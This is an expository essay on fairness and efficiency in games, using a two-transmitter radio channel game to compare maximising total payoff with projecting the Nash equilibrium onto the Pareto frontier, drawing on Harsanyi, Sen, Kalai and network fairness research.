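# Fairness and efficiency in games: maximising total payoff, and using the equilibrium to find a fair outcome

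## Payoffs, equilibrium and the Pareto frontier in one small game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. When players each do the best they can for themselves, the outcome is often inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for all of them. An agreement can fix this, but there are usually many better outcomes to agree on, and they divide the gains differently. The players, or whoever sets the rules, therefore also need a view about what is fair.

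A small example is enough to show the problem. Two people each run a radio transmitter on the same channel. In any time slot each of them either transmits or waits, without knowing what the other is about to do. The payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell, could be megabits delivered per second:

| | Player 2 transmits | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 transmits** | 1, 3 | 12, 0 |
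| **Player 1 waits** | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |

Alone on the channel, player 1 would get 12 and player 2 would get 6. Interference hurts player 1 much more, cutting its payoff to 1, while player 2's falls to 3.

### Why both players transmit

One strategy strictly dominates another when it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. In this game, transmitting strictly dominates waiting for both players. Waiting always gives a payoff of 0. Transmitting gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if player 2 also transmits and 12 if player 2 waits. It gives player 2 a payoff of 3 if player 1 also transmits and 6 if player 1 waits.

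A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Whatever the other player does, including choosing at random, waiting gives a lower payoff than transmitting, so neither player waits with positive probability in any equilibrium. The game's only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both players to transmit, with payoffs (1, 3).

That result depends on some data surviving a collision. Felegyhazi and Hubaux (2006), in *Game Theory in Wireless Networks*, describe a similar game, the Multiple Access Game, in which simultaneous transmissions destroy each other and both players lose a small transmission cost. The best reply to a transmitting rival is then to stay quiet, and there are two equilibria without randomness, in each of which one player transmits and the other stays quiet. When a game has several equilibria, it is unclear which one to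 use as a reference point. In the battle of the sexes, where a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, finds three equilibria, with payoffs of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3). The radio game has only one equilibrium, so we don't have to choose.

The game also differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game with a bad equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better under mutual restraint than under mutual aggression, but here mutual restraint means silence, which gives neither player anything. Each of the other three cells gives at least one player less than the equilibrium does, so the players would not both agree to leave the equilibrium for any other single cell and stay there.

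### What taking turns adds

Suppose instead that the players divide up the time slots. Player 1 transmits alone in a share *p* of them and player 2 transmits alone in the rest. Their average payoffs are

u1 = 12p and u2 = 6(1 − p).

When *p* = 1/4, the payoffs are (3, 4.5), which is better than (1, 3) for both players. Eliminating *p* gives u1 + 2·u2 = 12, the straight line from (12, 0) to (0, 6).

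A lottery has the same effect within a single slot. The players could spin a wheel that gives player 1 the channel with probability *p*, and their expected payoffs would lie on the same line. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) relies on the fact that any probability combination of two available agreements is itself an available agreement, whose utility is the corresponding weighted average. So if two payoff pairs are possible, every point on the straight segment between them is possible too, which means that the set of possible payoff pairs is convex.

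The payoff set contains every payoff combination the players can reach together, including by agreed lotteries or by taking turns. In the radio game it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 6). The equilibrium (1, 3) lies inside it, because 1 + 2·3 = 7, while points on the sloping edge satisfy x + 2y = 12. In any finite game, the payoffs that players can reach by coordinating their choices form the convex hull of the payoffs in the cells, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all (Tu and Juang, 2017, *The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points*).

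Coordination matters in that statement. Players who randomise separately reach less, and Tu and Juang note that the region open to them often resembles a sharp boomerang. The radio game shows why. Let player 1 transmit with probability *p* and player 2, independently, with probability *q*. The value of u1 + 2·u2 is 12 when exactly one of them transmits, 7 when both do and 0 when neither does, so on average it falls short of 12 by

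12(1 − p)(1 − q) + 5pq.

The first term is the payoff lost to unused slots, and the second is the payoff lost to collisions. Both terms are zero only when one player always transmits and the other never does, so independent coin-flipping reaches the line only at its two ends. For example, if each player independently transmits half the time, they get (3.25, 2.25), while alternating gives them (6, 3).

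Radio engineers share channels this way, by time or by frequency, though sharing does not always help. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2009) analyses two identical users and two frequency bands, where each user either keeps to one band or spreads its power over both in its own interest. When interference is weak, both users do better by competing than by keeping to separate bands. Stronger interference creates a prisoner's dilemma. Above a second threshold, the game becomes Chicken, in which each user would rather give way than have both compete. The radio game's numbers are based on interference strong enough to make separation worthwhile.

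Using the triangle assumes that players care only about their average payoffs, which would be false of someone making a phone call that cannot tolerate gaps. It also assumes that they keep to the agreement, even though transmitting still dominates in every slot. Player 1 could gain 1 by transmitting during player 2's turn, and player 2 could gain 3 by transmitting during player 1's. Something outside the single slot, such as a contract, a protocol or the prospect of later retaliation, has to remove that incentive.

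### The frontier, and the part of it that beats the equilibrium

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the radio game it is the whole sloping side of the triangle, u1 + 2·u2 = 12 with neither payoff negative. Along this side, player 1's payoff falls by two units for each unit player 2 gains.

Being on the frontier does little to recommend an outcome, since the frontier includes both (12, 0) and (0, 6). Tu and Juang note that, in general, an outcome can be Pareto efficient "despite huge disparities among individuals". An equilibrium can also be on the frontier, as two of the three equilibria are in the version of Chicken that Murphy (2025) plots in *Reinforcement Learning*.

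To narrow the choice, most theories of bargaining use the disagreement point, which is the payoffs the players get if they fail to agree. Garrido-Merchán describes it as each agent's fallback and remarks that designers of learning systems usually leave it implicit. Nash could treat it simply because his 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other without consent. Interference breaks that condition because player 2 can ruin player 1's signal without player 1's consent. We then need to predict what the players would do without an agreement, and the usual prediction, which Leshem and Zehavi also adopt, is the Nash equilibrium. That makes (1, 3) the disagreement point here, though it doesn't settle whether that point deserves any moral weight.

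An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their payoff at the disagreement point. Here that means u1 ≥ 1 and u2 ≥ 3, which leaves the segment of the frontier from (6, 3) to (1, 5.5). Every point strictly between those ends is better than the equilibrium for both players.

| Player 1's share of the slots | Payoffs | Change from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | (1, 5.5) | (0, +2.5) |
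| 1/4 | (3, 4.5) | (+2, +1.5) |
| 1/3 | (4, 4) | (+3, +1) |
| 1/2 | (6, 3) | (+5, 0) |
| 1 | (12, 0) | (+11, −3) |

Splitting the time equally, as in the fourth row, gives the entire gain to player 1, although it looks fair. Player 2 gets 3 from half the slots, the same as it was already getting from all of them with interference.

More realistic models also have a region of joint improvement, though it can be much smaller. Bacci, Sanguinetti and Luise (2015), in *Understanding Game Theory via Wireless Power Control*, let two transmitters choose any power up to a limit and measure payoff in data delivered per unit of energy. In their worked example, the equilibrium payoffs are 0.269 and 0.407 on a normalised scale. If both use less power, the payoffs rise to 0.278 and 0.446, gains of roughly 3% and 10%.

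### Welfare functions and the units they need

One way to pick a single outcome is to maximise a welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's payoffs into one number. The common choices are the sum of the payoffs, their product and the smallest payoff. Murphy uses the sum to define "welfare optimality" and the product to define "fairness optimality".

These functions can rank the same two outcomes differently, and so can a single function if somebody changes the scale of the payoffs. The second problem is serious because utility, which game theory normally uses for payoffs, has no natural scale. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents a person's preferences among outcomes and lotteries over outcomes. Nash notes that if *u* does this correctly, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. The unit and the zero are therefore both arbitrary, as they are for Celsius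 and Fahrenheit. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows that one can always choose them so that a person's worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. Nash puts the zero at the point of no cooperation.

None of this affects the analysis so far, because dominance, equilibrium, the frontier and individual rationality compare a player's payoffs only with that same player's other payoffs, and rescaling preserves those comparisons. Welfare functions combine different players' payoffs, so rescaling can change how they rank outcomes. Two points on the frontier are (6, 3), where player 1 has half the slots, and (4, 4), where player 1 has a third.

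| Scale | Half the slots | A third of the slots | Larger sum | Larger product | Larger minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (6, 3) | (4, 4) | half | half | a third |
| Worst = 0, best = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.33, 0.67) | tie | half | half |
| Equilibrium = 0 | (5, 0) | (3, 1) | half | a third | a third |

If the numbers are utilities, all three rows describe the same people with the same preferences. The sum's ranking depends on the units of the utility scales but not on their zeros, the product's depends on the zeros but not on the units, and the minimum's depends on both. On the second scale the frontier is the line u1 + u2 = 1, so every point on it has the same sum, and maximising the total does not determine how to share the channel.

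Adding up players' payoffs makes more sense when the payoffs measure a quantity with its own unit, such as money, delay or years of life. Six megabits per second is twice three, no matter whose radio receives them. Adding them still requires a judgement that a megabit, a minute or a year counts the same whoever gets it, but that judgement is about a definite quantity.

How far one can get without such a quantity is still an open research question. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) starts from a complaint by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. The paper defines utilities as comparable when there is such a thing, namely a change to the state of the world, available in any amount *t*, that raises everyone's utility by exactly *t*. Money would qualify if each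 person valued an extra dollar equally at every level of wealth and comfort. The definition doesn't remove the need for judgement, because some groups of people have several admissible common units, and different units generally lead to different rankings by total utility. Measuring everything in money doesn't guarantee comparability either. In one of the paper's examples, summing a standard monetary measure of well-being ranks two tax reforms in the opposite order from summing comparable utilities.

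Money, unlike megabits, can also be transferred between players. If the radio payoffs were dollars and player 1 could pay player 2, the best plan would be for player 1 to transmit all the time and share the proceeds. The frontier would become u1 + u2 = 12, and the players could maximise the total and still divide it fairly. The game as it stands allows no such payments. Player 2 can gain only through airtime, and each unit player 2 gains reduces player 1's payoff by two.

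Player 1 wants to be as close to (12, 0) on the frontier as possible and player 2 as close to (0, 6), so any choice of point needs a justification. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory did not determine which point they should choose. Nash pointed out that it gave the value of a game to each player only in the two-person zero-sum case, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Among later proposals, maximising the sum leads to (12, 0), which lies outside the individually rational segment. Others stay within the segment, for example by following a fairness line of fixed proportions from the equilibrium to the frontier.

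## The case for maximising the sum, and how it comes to favour one player

In the radio game, maximising the sum means letting player 1 transmit alone in every slot. The total rises from 4 at the equilibrium to 12, but player 2 loses the 3 it would get without an agreement. The rule looks hard to defend from this example alone. Its defenders rely on more general arguments, the most influential of which come from the economist John Harsanyi.

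### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being. For a long time they gave little argument for using the total. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill and Sidgwick took it for granted that well-being should be added up. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived this from premises that do not mention addition.

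The theorem is about lotteries over outcomes for a fixed group of people. It uses one ranking of the lotteries for each person, by how good they are for that person, and one overall ranking. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises:

1. The overall ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. In other words, one can give each outcome a number such that better lotteries have higher expected numbers.
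2. Each person's ranking satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that, on suitably chosen utility scales, one lottery is better overall than another exactly when people's expected utilities add up to more.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an intuitive proof, which we can run on points from the radio game, treating its payoffs as utilities. Compare two coin flips. One gives (4, 4) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (4, 0) on heads and (0, 4) on tails. In both cases each player has an even chance of getting 4 and an even chance of getting nothing, so by the third premise the flips are equally good. Let *W* be the overall utility of an outcome, with W(0, 0) = 0. Then

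½W(4, 4) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(4, 0) + ½W(0, 4),

and so W(4, 4) = W(4, 0) + W(0, 4). When only player 1's payoff varies, the overall ranking of lotteries has to match player 1's own ranking, which makes W(x, 0) a fixed multiple of x. The same goes for player 2. The result is W(x, y) = ax + by, with positive weights *a* and *b*. Changing the units of the two scales absorbs the weights and leaves a plain sum.

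The comparison of the coin flips is also the step that removes equality from consideration. The first flip always leaves the players equal, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Neither player has a reason to prefer one flip to the other, so Harsanyi's defenders conclude that the two are equally good. But anyone who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the first flip, and Greaves accepts that this gives them a principled reason to reject the third premise.

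Even if we grant its premises, the theorem does not recommend (12, 0). Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so a "sum of utilities" could have any set of positive weights built into it. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. In the radio game, the weights determine which player gets the channel. To settle the weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it makes sense only if we can compare one player's level with another's.

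Another objection, from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that utility in the theorem need not measure well-being. Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have more total utility than two people with 10 and 0, although total well-being is the same. Adding up such utilities gives priority to the worse off, so Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with the view known as prioritarianism. The theorem does establish a link between inequality and risk, since the sum is utilitarian if it is right to be neutral about gambles with one's own well-being and prioritarian if it is right to be cautious. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity, so he was free to make it precise by using the utilities that explain choices between lotteries.

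### Not knowing which player one will be

Harsanyi's other argument, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), starts from the claim that we make a moral judgement about a social arrangement, rather than express a personal preference, when we choose as if we had the same probability, 1/n, of ending up in each of its n positions. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which with equal probabilities is the average utility of the people in the arrangement. In a group of fixed size, the arrangement with the highest average utility also has the highest total.

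If you had to choose a rule for the channel before learning which radio you would own, you would give player 1 every slot, for payoffs of (12, 0), and accept an even chance of getting nothing. Your expected payoff would be ½·12 + ½·0 = 6, compared with 4.5 from splitting the slots equally, 4 from equalising the payoffs at (4, 4), and 2 from the equilibrium. This assumes that the payoffs are utilities, which already reflect how much you dislike risk. If they are only megabits, a cautious person could reasonably choose another rule.

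The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but reached a different conclusion. He held that people with no evidence about the odds should not assign probabilities, and should instead make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid assigning probabilities. If someone offers you either $100 if a certain candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses, your choice implies a view about whether the candidate's chances are above or below one half. By the same reasoning, people who prepare only for the worst position are behaving as if they were almost certain to occupy it, which Harsanyi thought unjustified.

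The assumption of equal chances is still disputed. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that a version of it in recent work by the philosopher Lara Buchak is untenable. In 1979 Sen raised a more basic doubt, about whether a choice made in pretended ignorance can settle a conflict between people who know who they are. Player 2, for example, gets no extra megabits because it might have owned the other radio. Sen also found it unclear what people would choose in such ignorance.

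### No waste, and losses that may even out

Maximising the sum at least guarantees efficiency. If some other outcome were better for one player and no worse for the rest, its total would be higher, so an outcome with the largest total must be on the Pareto frontier. The same holds for any weighted sum with positive weights.

A shared objective also helps players who act separately. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies compromise between agents who cannot communicate and whose actions contribute independently to everyone's payoffs. The joint result is Pareto optimal if they all maximise the same positively weighted sum of payoffs, but generally not if they maximise different sums, because one agent may then give up a lot to help somebody whom another agent could have helped by giving up less.

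In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) takes total reward as the target for an artificial planner that steers other learning agents. Baumann notes that the equilibrium with the highest welfare is always Pareto optimal, but a Pareto-optimal equilibrium need not have the highest welfare.

The Pareto frontier is a set of outcomes, and (12, 0) is one of them, so people are mistaken when they describe such an outcome as leaving the losing player far from the frontier. Player 2 can object that its payoff of 0 is far below what it would get at other points on the frontier. It could get as much as 5.5 without pushing player 1 below its equilibrium payoff.

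A defender of maximising the sum can argue that the rule should be judged over many sessions. Suppose that chance decides before each session which player has the stronger radio. If the owner of the stronger radio always gets the whole channel, each player averages 6 in the long run. They would average 4.5 by splitting the slots equally, 4 by equalising payoffs in every session and 2 at the equilibrium. These are the same numbers as in Harsanyi's thought experiment, but here both players actually receive them. Each player would therefore benefit from agreeing in advance to maximise the sum, provided that something makes the loser of a given session keep to the agreement.

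The roles don't have to rotate perfectly for player 2 to benefit from the rule. Suppose player 2 has the stronger radio in a fraction *q* of the sessions. Player 2 then averages 12*q* under the rule. At the equilibrium, the stronger radio gets 1 and the weaker gets 3, so player 2 averages *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*. The rule is better for player 2 than the equilibrium when *q* is above 3/14, or about 21%. It is better than equal payoffs of 4 in every session when *q* is above one third.

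But if player 2 has the weaker radio every time, the totals after a thousand slots are 12,000 and 0. In many settings there is reason to expect that the roles won't change often, because whatever makes somebody slower to benefit from one resource, such as illness, poor equipment or a remote location, often makes them slower to benefit from the next one too.

### How the slope of the frontier decides who gains

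When player 1 has a share *p* of the slots, the total payoff in the radio game is

12p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 6p.

The sum rises with *p* all the way to *p* = 1, because every slot that moves from player 2 to player 1 adds 12 and subtracts 6, a net gain of 6.

On a graph with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis, all outcomes with the same total lie on a line of slope −1. We find the largest total by sliding this line outwards until it is about to leave the payoff set. If the frontier is curved, the line last touches it where the frontier's slope is also −1, so a small move along the frontier takes from one player exactly what it gives the other. The radio game's frontier has a slope of −½ everywhere, so the line last touches it at the corner (12, 0). Maximising the total on any straight frontier gives the whole resource to the player who turns it into payoff at the better rate, even if the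 difference in rates is small.

Diminishing returns weaken this effect but don't reverse it. Suppose the most urgent data goes out first, so a share *p* of the slots gives player 1 a payoff of 12√p and the remaining slots give player 2 a payoff of 6√(1 − p). The frontier now bulges outwards, and the total is largest at *p* = 4/5, with payoffs of about (10.7, 2.7). Player 2 now gets something, but still less than the 3 it gets at the equilibrium. Player 1's payoff is four times player 2's, compared with twice if they split the slots equally.

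Sen (1979) criticised this pattern in *Equality of What?* In Sen's example, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Maximising the sum means giving the pleasure-wizard more income, so the disabled person has less money and also benefits less from each unit of it. Sen did not claim that this happens to everyone with a disadvantage. Someone whose life is going badly may gain more than others from extra income, and maximising the sum then favours them. If everyone has the same utility function, with diminishing returns, dividing a fixed amount equally maximises the sum, which Sen called "egalitarianism by serendipity". Maximising the sum works against people who are worse off in total and also gain less from the next unit. Player 2 is in that position whenever player 1 has more than a third of the slots.

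Harsanyi gave an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live several months longer with the drug. Harsanyi gives it to the otherwise healthy patient because it does far more good there, and he thinks common sense agrees. As in Sen's example, the resource goes to whoever benefits more from it.

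One can agree with Harsanyi's verdict without agreeing that we should always maximise the sum. Sen argued that disadvantage should have some weight of its own, not that it must always override a larger benefit. A rule that weighs both could still give the antibiotic to the healthy patient, because the difference in benefit is very large, while giving player 2 part of the channel. Maximising the sum, by contrast, takes account of how badly off someone already is only through how much they would gain.

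### Requiring that nobody lose

The obvious fix is to maximise the total while requiring that each player get at least their equilibrium payoff. The optimum is then (6, 3), which is the equal split of the slots. The total falls from 12 to 9, and player 1 gets the whole gain over the equilibrium.

The condition has moved the corner, but maximising the total still leads to it. Each extra unit for player 2 still means two fewer for player 1, so player 2 gets only the guaranteed minimum. If the minimum were 4, player 2 would get 4. Requiring player 2 to be strictly better off changes almost nothing either, because a gain of a thousandth of a megabit would be enough. Whoever sets the minimum therefore decides how the players share the gain, since maximising the total only ensures that player 2 gets no more than that minimum.

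### Changing the weights

Another reply is to count the losing player's payoff for more. If we count player 2's payoff three times over, its payoff from having the whole channel becomes 18, and the total is

12p + 18(1 − p) = 18 − 6p.

The sum is now largest at *p* = 0. The optimum moves to (0, 18) in the new units, or (0, 6) in the old ones, so player 1 gets nothing. If we also require that neither player do worse than at the equilibrium, the result is (1, 16.5) in the new units, and player 2 gets the whole gain.

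The switch happens when player 2's payoff counts twice as much as player 1's. At any lower weight, player 1 gets everything, and at any higher weight, player 2 does. At exactly double, every point on the frontier has the same weighted total of 12. No choice of weights picks out (4, 4), or any other compromise, as the single best outcome.

On a smoothly curved frontier, the weights affect the outcome more. Treutlein notes that every point on the frontier maximises the sum under some choice of weights. But this weakens the argument for the sum, since someone who already favours a particular compromise can always find weights that select it. Sen made a related point about scaling people's utilities so that equal numbers represent equal moral importance. The sum then gives the right answer by construction, and nobody need object to it, because the scaling already includes the judgement about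 importance.

A mechanical rule for putting both players on a common scale could avoid the need to choose weights by hand. Scaling each player's payoffs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best doesn't help, because every point on the frontier then has the same sum. Another rule is to rescale the payoffs so that both players' have the same variance. Supporters argue that this gives everyone equal voting power. Treutlein rejects it because it can leave a player worse off than with no compromise. In Treutlein's example, player 1 can give up 1 unit so that player 2 gains 3, and player 2 has nothing to offer in return. Their utilities already have the same variance, so maximising the sum means player 1 makes the sacrifice and ends up with −1 instead of 0.

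In the radio game, equalising the variances produces a result that is hard to take seriously, because who gets the channel depends on an assumption about behaviour that the agreement will replace anyway. To calculate a variance, we have to assume how often each combination of actions occurs. If each player independently transmits half the time, the standard deviations are about 5.07 and 2.49. Their ratio is 2.04, slightly above the switching point of 2, so player 2 gets the entire channel. If each transmits a quarter of the time, the standard deviations are about 4.66 and 2.36. Their ratio is then 1.97, so player 1 gets the entire channel.

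A better reply to the problem of units would be a real common measure of well-being. Harsanyi thought that comparisons between people rest on the psychological laws they share. If I had your biology and life history, I would have your tastes, so comparing your utility with mine means comparing two levels that I could have myself. We often make such comparisons badly, but on this view our mistakes are factual. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggests a more concrete unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive.

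If either proposal works, the weights are no longer arbitrary, but the outcome can be just as one-sided. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that if every just-noticeable increase counts the same, a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same rise in income. Sen calls such a person a pleasure-wizard. With a sound common unit, we could know that player 1 really benefits twice as much from each slot, but we would still have to decide whether player 1 should get all of them.

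### When the players can share the total

The objection to maximising the sum does not apply when the players can divide the total equally without reducing it. Suppose that both radios were equally good, each worth 12 on a clear channel. The Pareto frontier would be u1 + u2 = 12, so (6, 6) would have the same sum as (12, 0). Maximising the sum would then rule out collisions and idle slots, but it would not determine how the players divide the payoff.

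A small change can end this harmony if the players can share only by dividing the slots. If player 1's radio is improved to deliver 12.01, the sum is largest only when player 1 has the whole channel. As Sen complained, maximising the sum lets the smallest gain in the total outweigh the most blatant inequality.

Side payments are a more reliable remedy. If the payoffs are in dollars, player 1 can pay player 2 $7 of the $12 it collects, which leaves the players with (5, 7). The total is $8 more than the equilibrium total of $4, and each player gets $4 of that gain.

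Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that the major bargaining and arbitration solutions give the same result once players can make such payments. The paper calculates this result by splitting a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player's payoff is half the sum of the original payoffs, so both want the same thing, and in the radio game the best they can do is 6 each. In the competitive part, player 1's payoff is half the difference between its original payoff and player 2's, and player 2's is the negative of that. Both players transmit there, which gives them −1 and +1. Adding the payoffs from the two parts gives (5, 7).

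Their own example is one-sided in the same way as the radio game. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Left to themselves, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The total is largest when the second vendor goes to the airport instead, and they then earn $600 and $80. The second vendor loses $20 by cooperating unless the first shares the gain. If the first pays the second $160, they end up with $440 and $240, which is $140 more for each than when both go to the beach.

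The remedy works only if players can make binding agreements and a dollar is worth the same to each of them however many they already have, as Kalai and Kalai assume. Player 1 must also actually pay player 2. If player 1 keeps the money, player 2 still has nothing, and the possibility of compensation does not make (12, 0) any fairer.

Player 2 ends up with more than player 1 in the radio game, even though player 1 does all the transmitting. This is because the players share the gain equally starting from (1, 3), where player 2 is already ahead by 2.

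## The case for projecting the equilibrium onto the frontier

The split of $5 and $7 gives the players equal gains over the equilibrium, (1, 3). The same approach works without side payments. We choose the proportions in which the players should gain, then draw a line from the equilibrium with those proportions. This is a fairness line, and the point where it meets the Pareto frontier is the fair projection. In the radio game, if both players gain, the fair projection lies between (6, 3) and (1, 5.5).

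Anyone who uses this method has to explain why the equilibrium is a fair starting point and why the gains should follow one line rather than another.

### Competition without cartels

The most direct defence of starting from the equilibrium comes from research on computer networks. Kameda, Altman and colleagues (2012), in *Nash equilibrium based fairness*, consider a Nash equilibrium fair because it arises from fair competition, without coalitions such as cartels and syndicates. Kameda (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Studies on Information Networks and Distributed Systems*, adds that each participant's result comes from its own efforts and decisions, without collusion. On this view, an equilibrium is fair but wastes resources, and a good agreement would remove the waste while keeping the fairness.

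Kameda and colleagues define two kinds of outcome that do this. They call a Pareto-optimal outcome "Nash equilibrium based fair" if it is Pareto superior to an inefficient equilibrium. In the radio game this rules out (12, 0), but it allows every frontier point between (6, 3) and (1, 5.5), so the players would still have to agree on how to divide the gain. At most one outcome is "Nash proportionately fair", meaning that it is Pareto optimal and its payoffs are in the same ratio as those at the equilibrium.

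Inoie (2006), in *Studies on Optimal Control Problems in Communication Networks with Multiple Users*, expects that such an outcome "will satisfy all users" because it is efficient and reflects fair competition. That seems optimistic. Suppose two shopkeepers compete fairly and earn $1,000 and $3,000 a month. Both could accept those earnings as fair and still disagree about how to divide the savings from sharing a delivery van. The second might want three quarters of the savings, while the first might point out that there are no savings unless both join. To justify a proportional division from a fair equilibrium, we must also assume that competition has settled the ratio between the players' payoffs and that this ratio should govern whatever they gain by cooperating.

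### Keeping the proportions

The outcomes with the same proportions as the equilibrium (1, 3) are the points (*t*, 3*t*), which form a ray from the origin. The ray meets the frontier u1 + 2·u2 = 12 where *t* + 6*t* = 12. This gives *t* = 12/7 and payoffs of (12/7, 36/7), or about (1.71, 5.14). Player 1 transmits in one slot out of seven, and both payoffs are 71% higher than at the equilibrium.

Player 1 gets 12 from a clear channel, so it could match its equilibrium payoff of 1 by transmitting alone in one slot out of twelve. Player 2 gets 6 from a clear channel and could match its equilibrium payoff of 3 in six slots out of twelve. Taking turns gives both players their equilibrium payoffs in seven slots and leaves five spare. The proportional rule divides the spare slots in the same one-to-six ratio, so player 2 gets about 4.3 of the five.

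For any number of players, let the equilibrium payoffs be e1, …, en. The rule finds the largest *t* for which (*t*·e1, …, *t*·en) is in the payoff set. When the players divide up time on a resource that is worth ai to player *i* alone,

*t* = 1 / (e1/a1 + … + en/an).

The sum in the brackets is the fraction of the time that the players would need to reproduce the equilibrium by taking turns.

Only the ratio between the equilibrium payoffs affects where the ray ends. If worse interference lowered the equilibrium to (0.5, 1.5), the agreement would still give the players (1.71, 5.14). So neither player can gain by reducing both equilibrium payoffs in the same proportion.

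But a player who gets very little at the equilibrium also gets very little from the agreement. Suppose a collision left player 1 with 0.1 instead of 1, and everything else stayed the same. Both players would still transmit all the time. The ray through (0.1, 3) meets the frontier at about (0.20, 5.90), so player 1's share of the channel falls from a seventh to a sixty-first, even though it suffers more from interference than before. A defender of the rule can say that both players' payoffs roughly double, but player 1 gains only about 0.1.

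Kameda and colleagues apply their definitions to flow control, in which users of a shared network decide how fast to send data. Sending faster delivers more data but increases the delay for everyone. One measure of a user's payoff is "power", which Inoie defines as throughput divided by mean response time. Kameda and Altman (2008), in *Inefficient Noncooperation in Networking Games of Common-Pool Resources*, compare these games to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource.

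A small case shows the resemblance. Two users share a link that can handle 12 packets per millisecond. In the simplest queueing model, the mean response time is 1/(12 − *R*), where *R* is the total sending rate, so a user who sends at rate *r* has a power of *r*(12 − *R*). If one user sends at a rate of 4, the other does best by sending at 4 too, and both then have a power of 16. If each slowed down to 3, both would have 18. The largest possible total is 36, and the users can divide it however they like by choosing their shares of a total rate of 6. The ray through (16, 16) therefore ends at (18, 18), an improvement of 12.5%. With ten users, each user's power would rise from about 1.19 to 3.6, roughly tripling.

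If the players are identical, any rule that treats them alike will give them equal payoffs, so we can only choose between fairness lines by looking at games where the players differ.

### Equal gains and Kalai's proportional solutions

The equal-gains line adds the same amount *g* to each player's equilibrium payoff. In the radio game it consists of the points (1 + *g*, 3 + *g*), and it meets the frontier where

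(1 + *g*) + 2(3 + *g*) = 12.

This gives *g* = 5/3 and payoffs of (8/3, 14/3), or about (2.67, 4.67). Player 1 gets two of every nine slots. Player 2 is still 2 megabits ahead, as at the equilibrium, whereas the proportional rule widens the gap to about 3.4.

Pay rises work similarly. A 5% rise for everybody preserves the ratios between salaries, while a $2,000 rise for everybody preserves the differences. People who already earn more generally gain more from the percentage rise, and there are familiar arguments for both kinds.

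The economist Ehud Kalai studied a more general rule in 1977. In Kalai's proportional solutions, the players' gains over the disagreement point keep a ratio fixed in advance. With weights w1 and w2, the players move from (e1, e2) to (e1 + *g*·w1, e2 + *g*·w2), with *g* as large as possible. When the frontier is the line c1·u1 + c2·u2 = *k*, the formula is

*g* = (*k* − c1·e1 − c2·e2) / (c1·w1 + c2·w2).

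Equal weights give the equal-gains line, and in the radio game weights of 1 and 3 give the ray. But Kalai uses the same weights in every game, while Kameda and colleagues take new weights from each game's equilibrium.

Proportional solutions have two attractive properties. The first is that the players can negotiate in stages without changing the final result. Suppose they first agree to an arrangement that gives each of them 1 more than the equilibrium does, which takes them to (2, 4). If they then start from (2, 4) and again divide the gain equally, each gains another 2/3 and they finish at (8/3, 14/3), as before.

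The other property is monotonicity, which means that neither player loses when new agreements become possible and the disagreement point stays the same. For example, if player 1's radio improved so that a clear channel gave it 24 instead of 12, the equal-gains point would move from (2.67, 4.67) to (3.2, 5.2). Both players gain, so player 2 has no reason to oppose the upgrade. Maximising the sum would give player 2 nothing in either case. Kalai showed that, given some background conditions, only proportional solutions have this property.

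The guarantee does not cover changes that also move the equilibrium. In networks, extra capacity sometimes makes the equilibrium worse for everyone. Inoie found a case in which merging separate groups of servers into one larger system lowered every user's power, by about 10% at worst. The proportional rule is unaffected if everyone's payoff falls by the same percentage, because the ray keeps its direction. If the percentages differ, the ray changes direction, and someone can lose from the new capacity even after an efficient agreement.

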